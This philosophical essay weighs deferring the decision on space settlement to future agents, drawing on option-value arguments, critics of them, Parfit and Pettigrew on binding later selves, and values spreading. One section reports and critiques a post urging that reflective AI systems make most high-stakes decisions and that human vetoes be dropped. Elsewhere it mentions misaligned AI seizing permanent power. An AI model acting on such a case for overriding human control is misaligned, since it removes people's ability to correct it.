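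In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann replies to Christiano that value systems, especially altruistic ones, are almost never exact opposites; nobody wants to minimise total welfare, for example. If he is right, acting on our own values takes less from future people than it would in a zero-sum contest, which weakens the cooperative reason for deferring. But future agents would also be less likely to do exactly what we would hate, which makes deferring less dangerous.

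Another of Christiano's reasons is that it is easier to get approval and help for work that most people believe is good. He thinks this effect is large, because much of what altruists can achieve depends on the rest of the world being broadly on their side. Leaving a question open has this advantage over settling it one way, because people who disagree about the answer can all support waiting.

Christiano also cares about other people's values directly. To the extent that his values would still differ from theirs after reflection, he is "strongly inclined to give some weight to others' preferences". This weakens the case for deciding on behalf of future agents, because there may be little need to override them if they would agree with the decider on reflection, and their preferences still count for something if they wouldn't. In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) connects his wider moral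 outlook with treating other people's preferences, including preferences for coming into existence, as he would treat his own. He acknowledges that this raises problems about people who don't exist and may never exist. These problems are serious here because the decision to settle space would affect which people exist in the future.

*Considerations for growing the pie* adds two reasons. The first is that you might be wrong. If you give power to yourself or your friends, you give it to well-meaning people who may still disagree about important things, and it is optimistic to assume that they will use it perfectly. This is a reason to give less weight to a moral judgement that only you hold. A planner should wonder what she has missed if almost nobody else reaches her conclusion, even after careful thought.

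The second, which the post credits to work by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, concerns stakes. On some views, the long-term future matters more if our moral convictions are the kind that people converge on when they reflect. In that case, many others will come to agree with us anyway, so we would do better to make sure that good reflection happens than to increase our own group's influence.

The post describes these reasons as subtle considerations against seeking power, without claiming that they are always decisive. It allows that it may be right to claim some share of resources for one's own values.

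### If there is no overlap

It is easier to see what each reason contributes if future agents have fully orthogonal preferences.

If our successors aren't trying to answer our question, the argument from our own fallibility gives no reason to defer to them. We may be just as likely to be wrong, but they can't correct our mistakes. They disagree with us as a composer might disagree with an engineer about what to do with a piece of steel. The argument from stakes also fails, because it gives extra weight to worlds in which people converge, and these successors haven't converged with us.

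The practical reason can still hold, because the approval and help come from people alive now. But that also makes it a weak argument for deferring in particular. If most people today wanted to rule out settlement, ruling it out would have more public support than deferring.

Cooperation can also survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that two parties who care nothing for each other may still prefer a compromise to fighting, and that parties who want different things are often the easiest to satisfy together. But a fair compromise with orthogonal successors wouldn't leave everything to them. They don't care about X, so they lose little if we protect X in advance and leave them free to pursue Y and Z. If we deferred completely, we would give up something very important to us for very little benefit to them. The compromise is harder if a single choice, such as whether to settle at all,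 determines how much of everything there will be.

The direct concern for others' preferences survives too, but it changes the terms of the question. A person who would, on reflection, give weight to what her successors want cannot be wholly indifferent to their aims, because satisfying those aims is one of the things she values. In the yes-or-no model, let V be the value of the project apart from this concern, and let W be its value to the successors. If V and W are independent and have the same spread, and she gives the successors' preferences a weight of w, her full valuation is V + wW. Its correlation with W is:

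Effective overlap = w / √(1 + w²)

A weight of 0.3 gives an effective overlap of about 0.29, close to the figure implied by Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate. For a planner with no lean, any positive weight makes deferring worthwhile. Even if V and W had a correlation of −0.2, a weight above 0.2 would still make deferring the better choice.

The formula includes only the preferences of those who hold power. Someone who gives weight to other beings' preferences in general has no obvious reason to leave out the powerless, who might greatly outnumber the powerful. If settlement would benefit a few agents and create vast numbers of miserable animals or digital minds, the same concern would count against leaving the decision to those agents. It is also unclear how far the concern should extend. *Considerations for growing the pie* suggests there is some reason, perhaps a weak one, to cooperate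 even with misaligned AI systems. But many people who would give weight to their great-grandchildren's odd tastes would give none to a paperclip maximiser's.

If there is no overlap, the remaining reasons mostly support restraint and compromise. They support handing over the whole decision only if other agents' preferences matter a lot in themselves.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI systems

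*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, makes a much bolder proposal. It contains two separable claims: that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that those systems should be philosophically reflective.

The case for the first claim is that AI systems could be much more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped human character without any. A world with superintelligent AI will also face very difficult questions, such as how to divide the resources of space, and may have to answer them faster than people can. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that present systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. The evidence for this is mostly the quality of their answers to high-stakes questions,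 which is weak evidence of how they would behave with real power. The author accepts that hand-off should wait until there is good reason to think their friendliness is genuine.

The case for reflective systems is that moral mistakes could lose us almost everything of value. Bentham's Bulldog compares totalism, which measures a population's welfare by adding up everyone's, with critical-level views, on which an extra happy life is good only if it is happy enough. The best world on a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value that a totalist would think possible, and the totalist's best world might be bad on a critical-level view if it were full of lives below the critical level. On this argument, humans are unlikely to resolve such questions on their own and might ignore the right answers if AI systems gave them.

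To count as "reflective", the systems have to be genuinely interested in finding moral truths, hold some moral views that people don't hold, change their minds in response to good arguments, and be unwilling to lock in whatever they happen to value at the time. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing their philosophical ability with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best human philosophers. Other conditions for hand-off include strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, enough intelligence for the decisions they would make, and a record of good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

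The systems should then follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise pursue a reasonable compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For instance, half of humanity might become totalists, 30% might decide that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% might adopt a critical-level view. The systems would then make the decisions that a parliament with seats in those proportions would make.

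Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that a world without such guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. If both fractions are set at a tenth, hand-off can look attractive even if it is likely to fail. Suppose there are no moral truths, so that a successful hand-off brings a compromise world worth 10, while keeping humans in charge brings 1. If a failed hand-off brings 0, it is worth trying when the chance of success is above 10%. But if failure is as bad as success is good, at −10, the chance has to be above 55%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad the wrong AI systems would be, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving control to misaligned ones would be extremely bad.

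### Overlap or the quality of reflection

Bentham's Bulldog seems to rely on the quality of reflection rather than overlap. The systems are supposed to find answers that people have missed and might dislike. He is also much less tolerant of partial overlap than Brauner and Grosse-Holz are. If two careful moral views can each imply that the other's best world is nearly worthless or worse, then successors who share many of our values may still secure very little of what we want.

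The argument still assumes overlap, though. Bentham's Bulldog holds that if there are moral truths, our idealised selves would care about them. A person about to drink poison unknowingly has a reason not to, because she would refuse it if she knew. Similarly, we have a reason to pursue now what we would value with more knowledge and thought. If this is right, excellent reflection would lead both the AI systems and us to the truth, and the overlap would be complete. But it would be complete only on the assumption that good reflection leads to the same place from different starting points.

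If there are no moral truths, the overlap exists because designers told the systems to serve what humans would want on reflection, with each moral view getting influence in proportion to its support. Good reasoning alone would not produce this overlap. Bentham's Bulldog says that handing over to an AI system after arbitrary reflection could be disastrous, which implies that a system can reflect at length and still end up far from anything we would endorse.

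Defenders of a less specific hand-off face the same question. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* proposes passing the future to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. A commenter objects that no process is neutral, because reflection has many possible end points that depend on where it starts, and choosing a procedure already reflects the chooser's values. The author is not very worried about this and guesses that it would make little if any difference whether an AI system extrapolated his own values or those of all humanity. He cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future, so his extrapolated values might simply tell the system to consult everyone else's. This is the direct concern for others' preferences again, and it creates overlap only between people who have it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect only very limited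 moral convergence, so the assumption that reflection brings people together needs more support than Bentham's Bulldog gives it.

The same assumption also bears on whether humans should keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, which would only make his play worse. The comparison works because the beginner and Carlsen both want Carlsen to win. If Carlsen had some other goal, the beginner's veto might be worth having, even though Carlsen would still be the better player.

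Bentham's Bulldog also argues that human vetoes would tend to block the most valuable corrections, because the moral errors people haven't yet corrected are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. But people would resist just as strongly if the AI systems' values had gone wrong, and they might find it hard to tell the two cases apart. This is a good reason to make an early hand-off reversible, as the essay also suggests, with a legal process through which humans could take back control.

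## The case that overlap is missing where it is needed most

So far the model has used the same figure for overlap in every possible future. Critics of deferring think this hides the main problem, which is that overlap is probably lowest in the worst futures. Agents who share our reflected preferences would seldom create a future that we would want them to abandon. Agents who share few or none are much more likely to create one, and they would see no reason to abandon it. Average overlap could therefore look adequate because agreement is close in futures where little has gone wrong, even if there is no agreement in the futures that most need correcting.

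### Where the harm lies

The four invented figures that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use to separate doubt about values from doubt about agents also illustrate this problem. Each of the four cases has a probability of one quarter, so each contributes a quarter of its value to the average:

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused view | −25 | −2.5 (0 if they can refuse) |
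| Balanced view | −1.25 | 25 |

Without the ability to refuse, the three negative contributions add up to −28.75. That ability is worth only the 2.5 in the top right cell, so it removes about 9% of the expected harm. Most of the harm, −25, is in the top left cell, where the agents have no interest in refusing.

Average overlap in this example is one half, since there is an even chance of full agreement or none. If the harm were spread evenly, removing the correlation, settlement would be worth −55 on the suffering-focused view whichever agents were in charge, instead of −100 or −10. The average without refusal would still be −3.75, and average overlap would still be one half. But good agents who refused would prevent a loss of 55 instead of 10, so the option would be worth 13.75, more than five times as much as before.

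These numbers are made up, so the argument depends on whether the real pattern is similar. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect it to be, because future agents would need fairly good values and little selfishness to give up settlement on moral grounds, and such agents would probably settle space in a fairly good way if they went. They think most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI systems, who would make worse decisions than we could today.

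In the bell-curve model, learning that good agents will be in charge is like acquiring a strong lean towards going ahead. Suppose settlement by good agents has a mean value of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. It would be bad in only 16% of cases, and the power to refuse in those cases is worth about 0.8. Suppose settlement by indifferent agents has a mean of −10 and the same standard deviation. It would be bad in 84% of cases, and refusing in all of them would be worth about 10.8, but these agents never refuse. If each kind of agent is equally likely, the planner has no overall lean and gains about 0.4 by deferring. If she had put the average overlap of 0.5 and the overall standard deviation of about 14 into the simple formula, she would have expected a gain of 2.8.

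How much this matters depends on the moral view. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table, indifferent agents do only a little harm on the balanced view. They explain elsewhere in the essay that such agents would spend most resources on things we consider neutral and very little on things we disvalue, so these futures may be fairly close to zero in value. Someone confident in the balanced view therefore has less to fear from agents who can't be trusted to refuse. The objection is much more serious for people who think they might turn out to hold a suffering-focused view, and the option not to settle was supposed to reassure those same people.

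### Ability and motivation

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, reaches a similar conclusion by taking apart Bostrom's argument for preserving humanity's ability to recognise value. He reconstructs the argument in four premises:

1. We are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, our capacity to see what is valuable and to act on it.
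3. So there is great option value in preserving that capacity.
4. Preventing extinction preserves it.

The conclusion is that preventing extinction has great option value. Rozendal rejects the second premise. He accepts that we are unsure whether civilisation will do good and that extinction is mostly irreversible. But the holder of an option must also be able to choose well later, and Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest here.

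He asks whether a future humanity would be able to change course if it wanted to, and whether it would want to if the future looked bad. Ability here includes coordination as well as physical power. This gives four possibilities:

| | Able to change course | Unable to change course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Motivated to change a bad course** | Has a real option, but is probably on a good course already | Wants to change course but can't |
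| **Not motivated** | Could change course but won't | Neither wants to nor can |

Only the top left cell contains option value. A humanity in that cell would be wise, powerful and coordinated, and Rozendal thinks such a humanity would be unlikely to face a bad future. Most of the futures people worry about involve a humanity that is powerful but unwise or uncoordinated.

His criticism seems to bear on two premises. He challenges the fourth because humanity may survive without the wisdom or coordination to steer. If humanity does have both, it will rarely need to correct a disastrous course, which is his objection to the second premise. That objection works only if option value means the value of abandoning a bad future. For Bostrom, the wisdom that makes a rescue unnecessary is part of what is worth preserving, and it may be why the futures in the top left cell are good. The objection to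 the fourth premise is therefore the stronger one against Bostrom.

Rozendal's objection is also stronger against MacAskill's option of ending humanity's existence than against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's option of not settling space, because agents might be willing to stay on Earth but unwilling to end their civilisation.

One weakness of the grid is that it describes a society at a single moment. A society can inherit a bad course from less careful predecessors, become wiser, and then change it, as people who want to end factory farming are trying to do now. If societies often become wiser after the harm has begun but before it becomes permanent, the top left cell will contain more futures in need of correction than Rozendal allows. The objection therefore depends partly on when societies become wiser.

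### Harm that nobody chooses

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers what people should do if their main concern is to prevent bad things, especially suffering. He responds to the claim that even a 1–20% credence in views that value creating a very good future would make preventing extinction a top priority. The argument for this claim is that preventing extinction ensures our descendants will be around to work out whether a suffering-focused view is right and, if it is, to avoid settling space or settle it with great care.

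Gloor thinks this plan applies a suffering-focused value system "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The greater danger is that compassionate people never gain control and that events pass a point of no return without anyone choosing the result.

Among his examples of past causes of large-scale suffering, only sadism and the hatred of outgroups involve people who want others to suffer. Wild animals suffer because of Darwinian competition, economic competition makes some people's lives worse, farmed animals suffer because of indifference, and civilians suffer in sieges because armies are fighting over something else. In these cases, there may never be a moment when someone considers whether the suffering should happen and could be persuaded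 to say no.

Advanced AI could make such a process permanent. Gloor expects a superintelligent system's goals to be much more stable than individual people's values or a constitution, and thinks such systems could stay in control for millions of years. A system that didn't care about suffering might create huge numbers of sentient worker programs because they were slightly more efficient, or run detailed simulations of evolution for research. Gloor acknowledges that people disagree about whether digital minds could be sentient, but argues that even a 5% chance would matter a great deal, given how many there might be.

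Gloor's discussion of near misses suggests that more overlap is not always safer. An AI system with a random goal would have no particular reason to create minds. A system with nearly human values might create a great many, because humans value sentient life, and might fail to notice that some of them were suffering. It might also try to create as many happy minds as possible while being wrong about what makes a mind happy. A rival could also threaten it by threatening to do things that humans hate, which would have no effect on a system indifferent to those things.

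Gloor thinks most failures of this kind would cause about as much suffering as an ordinary misaligned system, but that the worst might cause more. If he is right, a planner cannot assume that successors who share some of her values are safer than successors who share none. She needs to know whether they share her concern about what could go wrong as well as her hopes.

Gloor still expects work on AI alignment to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views, and strongly positive if researchers give special attention to the worst failures. For example, he favours systems that people can still correct, and advises against trying to fully specify human values for early systems.

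### When it is too late to turn back

Even a humanity with good values might lose the ability to act on them together. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post that gathers several versions of this objection, quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). DiGiovanni points out that people might start settling space before humanity has reflected enough together on morality. The distances between the resulting civilisations could then make it very hard for them to coordinate on preventing suffering, or on any other moral aim.

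Suppose settlers on a planet 1,000 light years from Earth discover that the digital workers used in every settlement are in constant pain. They can free their own workers at once, but a warning would take at least 1,000 years to reach Earth, and a reply at least as long again. By the time the warning arrived, people on Earth might have very different values, and ships carrying the same technology might have travelled hundreds of light years further. The settlers are wise enough to see the mistake and care enough to correct it, but it is already too late for them to correct most of it.

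This problem would arise without any correlation between overlap and outcomes, and even if every settlement had fully parallel preferences, provided the settlements discovered the mistake only after spreading out. So it matters both whether and when future agents become wise. A planner who expects her descendants to reach the right view in 10,000 years has little reason to defer to them on settlement if their ships will leave in 200 years. She should ask how much overlap to expect among the people who will hold power when settlement begins.

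But Brauner and Grosse-Holz's option includes a decision not to settle any further, so the first departures need not use it up. Settlers could also agree on rules before they left or build restrictions into their machines, though they would need to know in advance which mistakes to guard against. And if distance makes early settlement hard to correct, that is a reason to delay settlement, which would keep options open.

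DiGiovanni's other point is about AI systems that permanently take power from humans. Such systems could cause extreme suffering, and people could no longer act on what they learned from reflection, just as if humanity had died out. So wanting to keep options open is a reason to prevent both outcomes, and doesn't by itself show that preventing extinction should take priority.

### Where some option value survives

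The critics leave room for deferring to have some value. Rozendal allows that there could be rare cases in which a wise and powerful humanity discovers good reason to think its future will be bad and can't improve it in any way less drastic than ending itself. He adds that a small group could also gain the power to end humanity and use it when the future looked extremely good. That risk makes the option less valuable.

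Gloor gives three reasons why some option value remains. The simplest is that careful reflection won't remove every risk of suffering. Even a future in which 99% of an enormous population is very well off would contain astronomical suffering if the other 1% were in misery. Good agents might still find a lot to put right, so the −10 in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table might be too small.

Gloor's next reason is that our descendants will know more about the world. They might discover, for example, that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe is a bigger danger than causing it, which he currently thinks unlikely. Nobody could act on that discovery if humanity had died out.

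Gloor's remaining reason involves a correlation between the planner's considered values and her descendants' values, which favours deferring. Suppose that, by the standards of a view that values creating happiness, the future is worth 100 if most people come to adopt the view and 20 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the future looks worth 60 by those standards today. But suppose the planner would accept the view on reflection only if her descendants would too. Then the future is worth 100 in every case in which she would hold the view, so survival is worth more than it appears.

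This point doesn't remove the original problem, because it concerns how much there is to gain if the optimistic view is right, while the critics worry about what happens if the pessimistic view is right. Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a lot more important, though not overwhelmingly so. It isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in views that value creating a good future, but it becomes highly relevant as that credence grows.

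One comment on the 2023 post suggests that the critics may still be too optimistic about reflective futures. The commenter thinks that thoughtful people might knowingly accept terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness, or continue to believe in harsh retribution. On this view, option value is most reliable when the person who defers a decision will also make it later. The comment gives the example of paperclip maximisers who postpone converting the universe into paperclips to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, which doesn't help anyone who doesn't want paperclips.

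### Preventing extinction and keeping options open

Another commenter objects to the post's title because people may take it to mean that increasing option value doesn't work in general. The post's argument is about preventing extinction as a way to keep options open, but there are other ways, such as delaying irreversible settlement, preventing one group from seizing permanent control, or building AI systems that people can correct. These can do some good even in futures where nobody would choose to stop, because they make it less likely that indifferent agents end up in charge.

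This seems right, though the objection extends somewhat beyond extinction. The post's author says that an earlier version was also aimed at a different argument, that future people can coordinate to prevent extreme suffering as long as we avoid bad forms of lock-in in the near term. That argument makes the same assumption about how future people will behave. In the same exchange, the author also denies that preventing a bad lock-in is always good, since a disappointing but stable state might prevent something much worse that would remain possible if we kept our options open.

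Deferring does little good in futures run by indifferent agents, but this favours deciding now only if the decision would still bind those agents. Suppose we could ban settlement today, but only good agents would obey. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example, the indifferent agents would still settle, at a value of −100 or −5, while the good ones would stay at home even when settlement would have been worth 100. The average value would be −26.25, compared with −1.25 if we left the decision open. A ban that bound everyone would be better than deferring, but it is hard to see how people today could impose one on a misaligned superintelligence.

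So a present decision can be worse than deferring, because the agents who most need to be restrained would ignore it, and those same agents are the reason deferring is disappointing. Changing who holds power and how they are likely to use it is more promising. In the same example, with refusal possible, the future is worth 50 on average under good agents and −52.5 under indifferent ones, so raising the probability of good agents by about two and a half percentage points would be worth as much as the option not to settle.

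### Improving the future that survives

Gloor argues that making the future better if humanity survives is probably at least as important as preventing extinction, even for people who care most about creating happiness, and that it is a safer choice for people who are unsure. He recommends work on AI policy and alignment in particular, and also mentions international cooperation, better institutional decision-making and greater concern for non-human minds. The 2023 post makes a similar recommendation.

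None of this is an argument for making extinction more likely. Gloor thinks some work to reduce extinction risk might be harmful by purely suffering-focused standards. But he says people with those values should not increase the risk and should look for cooperative ways to prevent suffering. Most people care a great deal about humanity's survival, and he regards protecting it as a reasonable part of a compromise between moral views.

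A catastrophe could also set civilisation back without causing extinction. Gloor estimates that a large-scale catastrophe caused by biological or nuclear weapons would be about 80–93% likely to delay space settlement without preventing it. The survivors' descendants might then settle space with worse values or less stable institutions. Rozendal likewise thinks that most disasters of the relevant kinds would disrupt civilisation without ending it and would probably make the long-term future worse. Reducing the sources of extinction risk could therefore be good even if the future were, on average, worse than extinction.

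DiGiovanni, who doubts that reducing extinction risk is clearly good, also gives several reasons against ever trying to increase it. The attempt could badly discredit efforts to reduce suffering, and it would be deeply uncooperative towards people with other values. It might cause a catastrophe that humanity survives in a worse condition. And anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be very reluctant to act on a conclusion so far from common sense, especially when the act can't be undone.

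## The case for acting on one's own values now

Critics of the option value argument worry about future agents who are indifferent or disorganised. But a person might also refuse to defer to thoughtful, altruistic descendants, because they could be altruistic by standards she would never accept. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that their argument is weaker for people whose moral views would hardly change on reflection, and for people whose views would still be very unusual after it.

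### Views that reflection would not change

If a person already holds the moral view she would hold after reflection, future agents have no moral insights to discover on her behalf. They could make a better decision than hers only if they knew more facts.

A planner who is certain of her values can still have good reason to defer if she is unsure of the facts. Suppose she is certain that insect suffering would matter, but thinks there is only an even chance that insects can suffer. Settling a planet full of insects would be worth 40 if they can't suffer and −60 if they can. The average is −10, so if she decides now, she refuses and gets 0. Successors who know the answer and share her concern would settle only if insects can't suffer, which is worth 20 on average. Successors who don't share her concern would settle regardless, which is worth −10 on average. Deferring is better than refusing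 if the chance that they share her concern is above a third, so fairly modest overlap is enough.

A stable view is a stronger reason not to defer if it settles the practical question whatever the facts are. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness could justify creating extreme suffering would oppose settlement on almost any realistic forecast. She is therefore very confident about what to do, and the more confident she is, the more future preferences must overlap with hers to justify deferring.

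People can't easily tell whether their views are stable. Feeling certain is weak evidence, since people with very different values have felt equally certain. Having heard the best objections for years without changing one's mind is better evidence, though a closed-minded person wouldn't have changed her mind either. A person can also make her view stable by choosing a mild form of reflection, in which she learns new facts but keeps her moral intuitions. By that standard, her intuitions contain no errors for future agents to correct.

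### Views that others would oppose

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a person's moral view very unusual if some of that person's reflected preferences would be the opposite of those of most of humanity.

One example is Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and has considered whether basic physical processes might be faintly sentient. Suppose that he and future people all came to care about these processes. Tomasik expects that future people would still be more likely to make physics livelier, which he would oppose. They would disagree with him about what to do for the things they all cared about.

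In the yes-or-no model, this makes the overlap negative. With an overlap of −0.2 and a σ of 10, a planner with no lean loses about 0.8 by deferring. The more such successors know, the worse they are for her, because they more reliably achieve what she doesn't want.

Few unusual views directly oppose what other people want. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, and people concerned about wild animals want to reduce their suffering. The two groups may disagree about destroying a habitat, but neither objects to the other's goal in itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such groups have far more room for compromise than groups with opposite aims. For example, both might accept technology that improved wild animals' lives while leaving their habitats in place. Someone whose concerns are merely rare should expect successors to neglect those concerns rather than oppose them, which is a milder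 problem.

She also has to predict that her view will still be unusual after reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say in a note that, on some empirical and metaethical assumptions, someone should keep her preferences even if most reflective, altruistic agents have the opposite ones. If careful people tend to discover moral truths, widespread disagreement is evidence that she is wrong now and would change her mind, but if values depend mostly on temperament and upbringing, it may be evidence only that other people are different. An unusual view is therefore a strong reason against deferring only if it is also fairly stable.

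Someone in this position might trust only herself with the decision. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* thinks option value works best when one's own options stay open. The commenter doesn't trust humanity to make the same choices and often expects the exact opposite. But even deferring to oneself involves some risk of value drift because, as the commenter admits, a person may lose her ideals, become selfish or come under corrupting influences.

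### Binding a later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Pettigrew (2018) retells it with named characters in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Pyotr, a nineteenth-century Russian count and a fervent socialist, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but he has seen many young socialists lose their ideals as they grew older. So he signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it.

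Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because a person who has received a promise can normally release the other party from it, and Pyotr received this one. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, someone else, so he cannot release Anna, just as a man cannot release his father from a promise made to his mother. On this account, what matters is how strongly two selves are connected through shared memories, beliefs and values.

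Pettigrew builds a theory of choice on similar ideas. He proposes that a person whose values change over her life evaluate each option by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value it. She may give more weight to selves with whom she shares more memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are closer to her present ones. Only values that bear on the decision count towards this closeness.

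One of Pettigrew's examples is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit 10% of his future pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew gives no figures, but suppose that committing is 4 units better than not committing by the values of Fernando's past and present selves, and 8 units worse by those of his retired self. Fernando should then commit if his retired self gets less than a third of the total weight. Pettigrew thinks the retired self should get relatively little weight, because its values are far from Fernando's current ones, and that committing is the right choice.

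Weighting a future self by how close its values are to present ones can limit the influence of extreme later preferences, which weighting by closeness in time can't do. If Fernando gave his retired self less weight only because retirement was a long way off, a strong enough later preference for keeping the money would always win. Pettigrew replies that as the later preference becomes more extreme, it also moves further from Fernando's present values and loses weight. But the weight has to fall fast enough for his present values to prevail. If the retired self's stake rose from 8 units to 36, its share of the weight would have to be below a tenth.

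A different problem arises when a choice changes the chooser's values. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between careers in conservation and the police. She would find police work frustrating now, but she expects the job would change her values until it suited her. Suppose the conservation job is worth 6 to every one of her selves, while the police job is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the self it would produce. If she decides by a weighted average of these values, she should join the police when that later self gets more than a quarter of the weight. Pettigrew worries about making it too easy to abandon one's values in this way, which people often call selling out.

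### From later selves to later generations

Pettigrew's condition about relevant values applies well here, since the overlap that matters is on the question being decided. Descendants who share our love of music and family might still be the wrong people to decide whether to seed a planet with insects, if they disagree with us about insects. Aneri's case also applies. People born in a civilisation that had settled space would probably approve of settlement, but if settlement had produced the values behind their approval, it would be poor evidence that we would approve on reflection.

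Binding later people looks most reasonable in cases like Pyotr's. He can predict how his values will change, and he has reason to distrust the change because giving up his socialism would let him keep the land. The peasants also have little power to protect themselves. We might have similar grounds to bind descendants who would profit from creating miserable digital workers. We have much less reason to bind descendants just because their values will differ from ours, since we haven't watched other civilisations grow up and lose their ideals.

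Parfit's explanation makes binding harder to justify in one respect. If the older Pyotr is like another person, then the younger one is closer to deciding for someone else than to governing his own life. Our descendants really will be other people. An individual may be free to care less about a future self who has become a stranger to her, but it doesn't follow that a generation may care less about later people because they disagree with it.

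The theory also measures closeness to the values a person has now, which may be far from those she would have on reflection. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Other things being equal, the theory would give less weight to the Giang he hopes to become. If Pyotr had changed his mind because he learned that the transfer would ruin the peasants, Anna would have served his ideals better by cancelling the document. Someone who wants to act on the preferences she would have on reflection needs to distinguish such changes from corruption.

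Pettigrew describes one way earlier people can have a claim on later ones. In his example, Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go to university. Pettigrew thinks Roshni may let this tip a close decision. He also argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices must give some weight to the preferences of those who made the sacrifices. The duty is stronger if the sacrifice was large and if the beneficiaries accepted the benefit voluntarily.

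This principle applies between generations without any assumption about personal identity. If we made real sacrifices for our descendants, they might owe our wishes some weight when they decided about settlement. But this duty would still leave the decision with them, and an agent that didn't feel it, such as a paperclip maximiser, would ignore our wishes.

Descendants may also not know their ancestors' reasons, whereas an older person has usually taken her own earlier reasons into account. On the view that there are objective values to learn about, her latest judgement therefore already contains what was worth keeping in her earlier ones. Pettigrew, who doesn't hold that view, points out that we can't assume the same about Roshni and her grandmother. Descendants can reject a moral idea because they have refuted it, or because nobody told them why their ancestors believed it. That is a reason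 to leave them good records and arguments, and perhaps to trust them a little less than a person would trust her older self.

### Spreading values to raise the overlap

Someone who expects future preferences to overlap little with their own could try to increase the overlap by spreading their values. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* that people with uncommon values can often achieve more this way than by helping humanity survive.

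His example is Bob, who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people would find this pointless or horrifying. Suppose N people compete to shape the future, U of them support utilitronium, and each has an equal chance of deciding the outcome. If a future full of utilitronium is worth 1 to Bob, any other future is worth about 0, and the chance that humanity settles space is P, then the future is worth P × U/N to him, where U/N is a simple measure of overlap.

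Bob can raise P by working against extinction, or raise U by persuading people. Because the two are multiplied together, he should choose whichever he can increase by the larger percentage. Tomasik guesses that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but could plausibly increase the number of utilitronium supporters by something like 1%, 5% or 10%. Persuasion would then be 10 to 100 times as effective. The advantage depends on starting with few supporters. If there were already 50 million, gaining 50,000 more would increase the number by only 0.1%.

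If Bob also places some value on other futures, survival matters more. Suppose there are 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, and an ordinary future is worth a ten-thousandth as much as utilitronium. Tomasik's formula then makes a given percentage reduction in extinction risk 11 times as valuable as the same percentage increase in supporters. Persuasion still looks easy, because 55 new supporters would match a 0.1% reduction in risk. But if an ordinary future is worth a hundredth as much as utilitronium, matching that reduction would take about 5,000 new supporters, doubling the original number. Bob's choice therefore depends on how much he would value a future run by people who only partly agree with him.

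Tomasik considers the objection that people will find the right values anyway as they become more intelligent. He replies that agents must become better at reasoning and planning to survive, but no similar pressure moves them towards the things he cares about. Values might also drift so much that no campaign has a lasting effect. Tomasik thinks this very likely, but sees some chance that a future civilisation will find a way to preserve its goals permanently, and then the values people held at that time would matter for a very long time.

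Tomasik has since withdrawn the essay insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas with many participants. In a note on his website, Reducing Suffering, he credits Christiano's case against moral advocacy. He now thinks that purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources, but that people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about.

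Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, has argued for a less idiosyncratic kind of values spreading, which widens moral concern to include more kinds of sentient beings. Animals and digital minds can't campaign for themselves, so this differs from a contest in which each side promotes its own vision. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think improving today's values is generally less urgent and offers less leverage than preventing extinction. But they allow that widening people's empathy could be urgent and highly effective if humanity soon becomes able to preserve its goals, or if values are hard to change for other reasons.

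### Overconfidence and zero-sum contests

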